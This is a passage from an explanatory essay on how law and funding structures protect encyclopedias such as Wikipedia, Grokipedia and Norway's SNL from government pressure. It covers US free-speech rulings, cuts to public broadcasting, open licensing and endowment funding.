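The First Amendment probably stops American governments from telling an encyclopedia which views to publish. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In 2024 it similarly said that a state can't override a social media company's choices about what to show merely to get a better political balance. Laws that required Grokipedia to be neutral or Wikipedia to cite more conservative newspapers would probably fail for the same reason.

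Officials can't get round this with threats. In another 2024 case, the National Rifle Association accused a New York regulator of pressing insurers to drop it because of its views on guns. The justices unanimously allowed the claim to go ahead. A threat to remove Wikipedia's tax exemption because of its articles could face the same objection, although the Foundation would have to prove the motive.

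The rules on disclosure are less clear, as X's successful challenge to California's reporting law showed. Courts have let states require plain facts in advertising, such as the full cost of a service, but those rulings may not apply to an encyclopedia, because it isn't an advertisement.

Public funding gives governments more room to control what a reference work contains. A government can publish its own encyclopedia and decide its content. When it funds someone else's, it can set rules for the work it pays for but generally can't control what the recipient says with other money. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a ban on editorials by public broadcasters that took federal grants. An independent association like SNL's would therefore have some protection in the United States, but these protections would not require Congress to keep funding it.

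Nobody yet knows how far these rules apply to text that no person wrote. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered in the 2024 social media case whether a company's choices are still protected if it leaves them to an AI system. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Grokipedia's owner would have a better argument for protection than most chatbot companies, because it publishes standing articles under its own brand and chooses the instructions that produce them. Courts could also protect AI text for the sake of the people who want to read it.

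### Which safeguards have held

Having several funders has worked best. SNL survived its publisher's departure because two foundations funded it until the universities were ready to take over. But the Danish foundations' refusal to cover running costs shows that private donors won't always replace state funding.

Multi-year funding delays a crisis but doesn't prevent one. Lex had a four-year grant but faced closure in the third year because no funding had been settled for after the grant ended. American public broadcasting had a stronger safeguard: Congress approved its money two years ahead to protect it from political pressure. But in May 2025 Trump ordered an end to federal funding for the broadcasters NPR and PBS, calling their coverage biased, and in July Congress cancelled $1.1 billion that it had already approved.

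An independent board didn't protect that money either. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting, a private nonprofit, existed partly to shield broadcasters from politicians. It went to court when Trump tried to remove three of its directors. But it had no other large source of income, and its board voted to dissolve it in January 2026. NPR kept broadcasting because it got only about 1% of its budget directly from the federal government, but many small local stations depended far more on federal money. SNL's board has not yet faced a government that wanted to control it.

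Open licences and public edit logs protect an encyclopedia's content better than they protect the institution that maintains it. If the Norwegian state closed an openly licensed encyclopedia, others could republish its articles, but they would still have to find staff and experts to update them. Researchers could measure Ruwiki's changes because the original articles were still public on Wikipedia, but having the originals available didn't stop the changes or restore the text for Ruwiki's readers.

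Publishing from another country helps if the publisher is willing to lose readers. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 over articles that linked its government to extremist groups in Syria. The Wikimedia Foundation refused to remove the articles, and readers in Turkey went without Wikipedia until January 2020, after the country's Constitutional Court had ruled that the block violated freedom of expression.

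A country could avoid yearly arguments over grants by giving its encyclopedia an endowment, a single large sum to invest. At 2021 costs, SNL would need about 750 million kroner, or roughly 135 kroner from each Norwegian, earning 4% a year after inflation. Parliament would find that harder to approve than a small annual grant, but a later government couldn't close the encyclopedia just by leaving it out of the budget.
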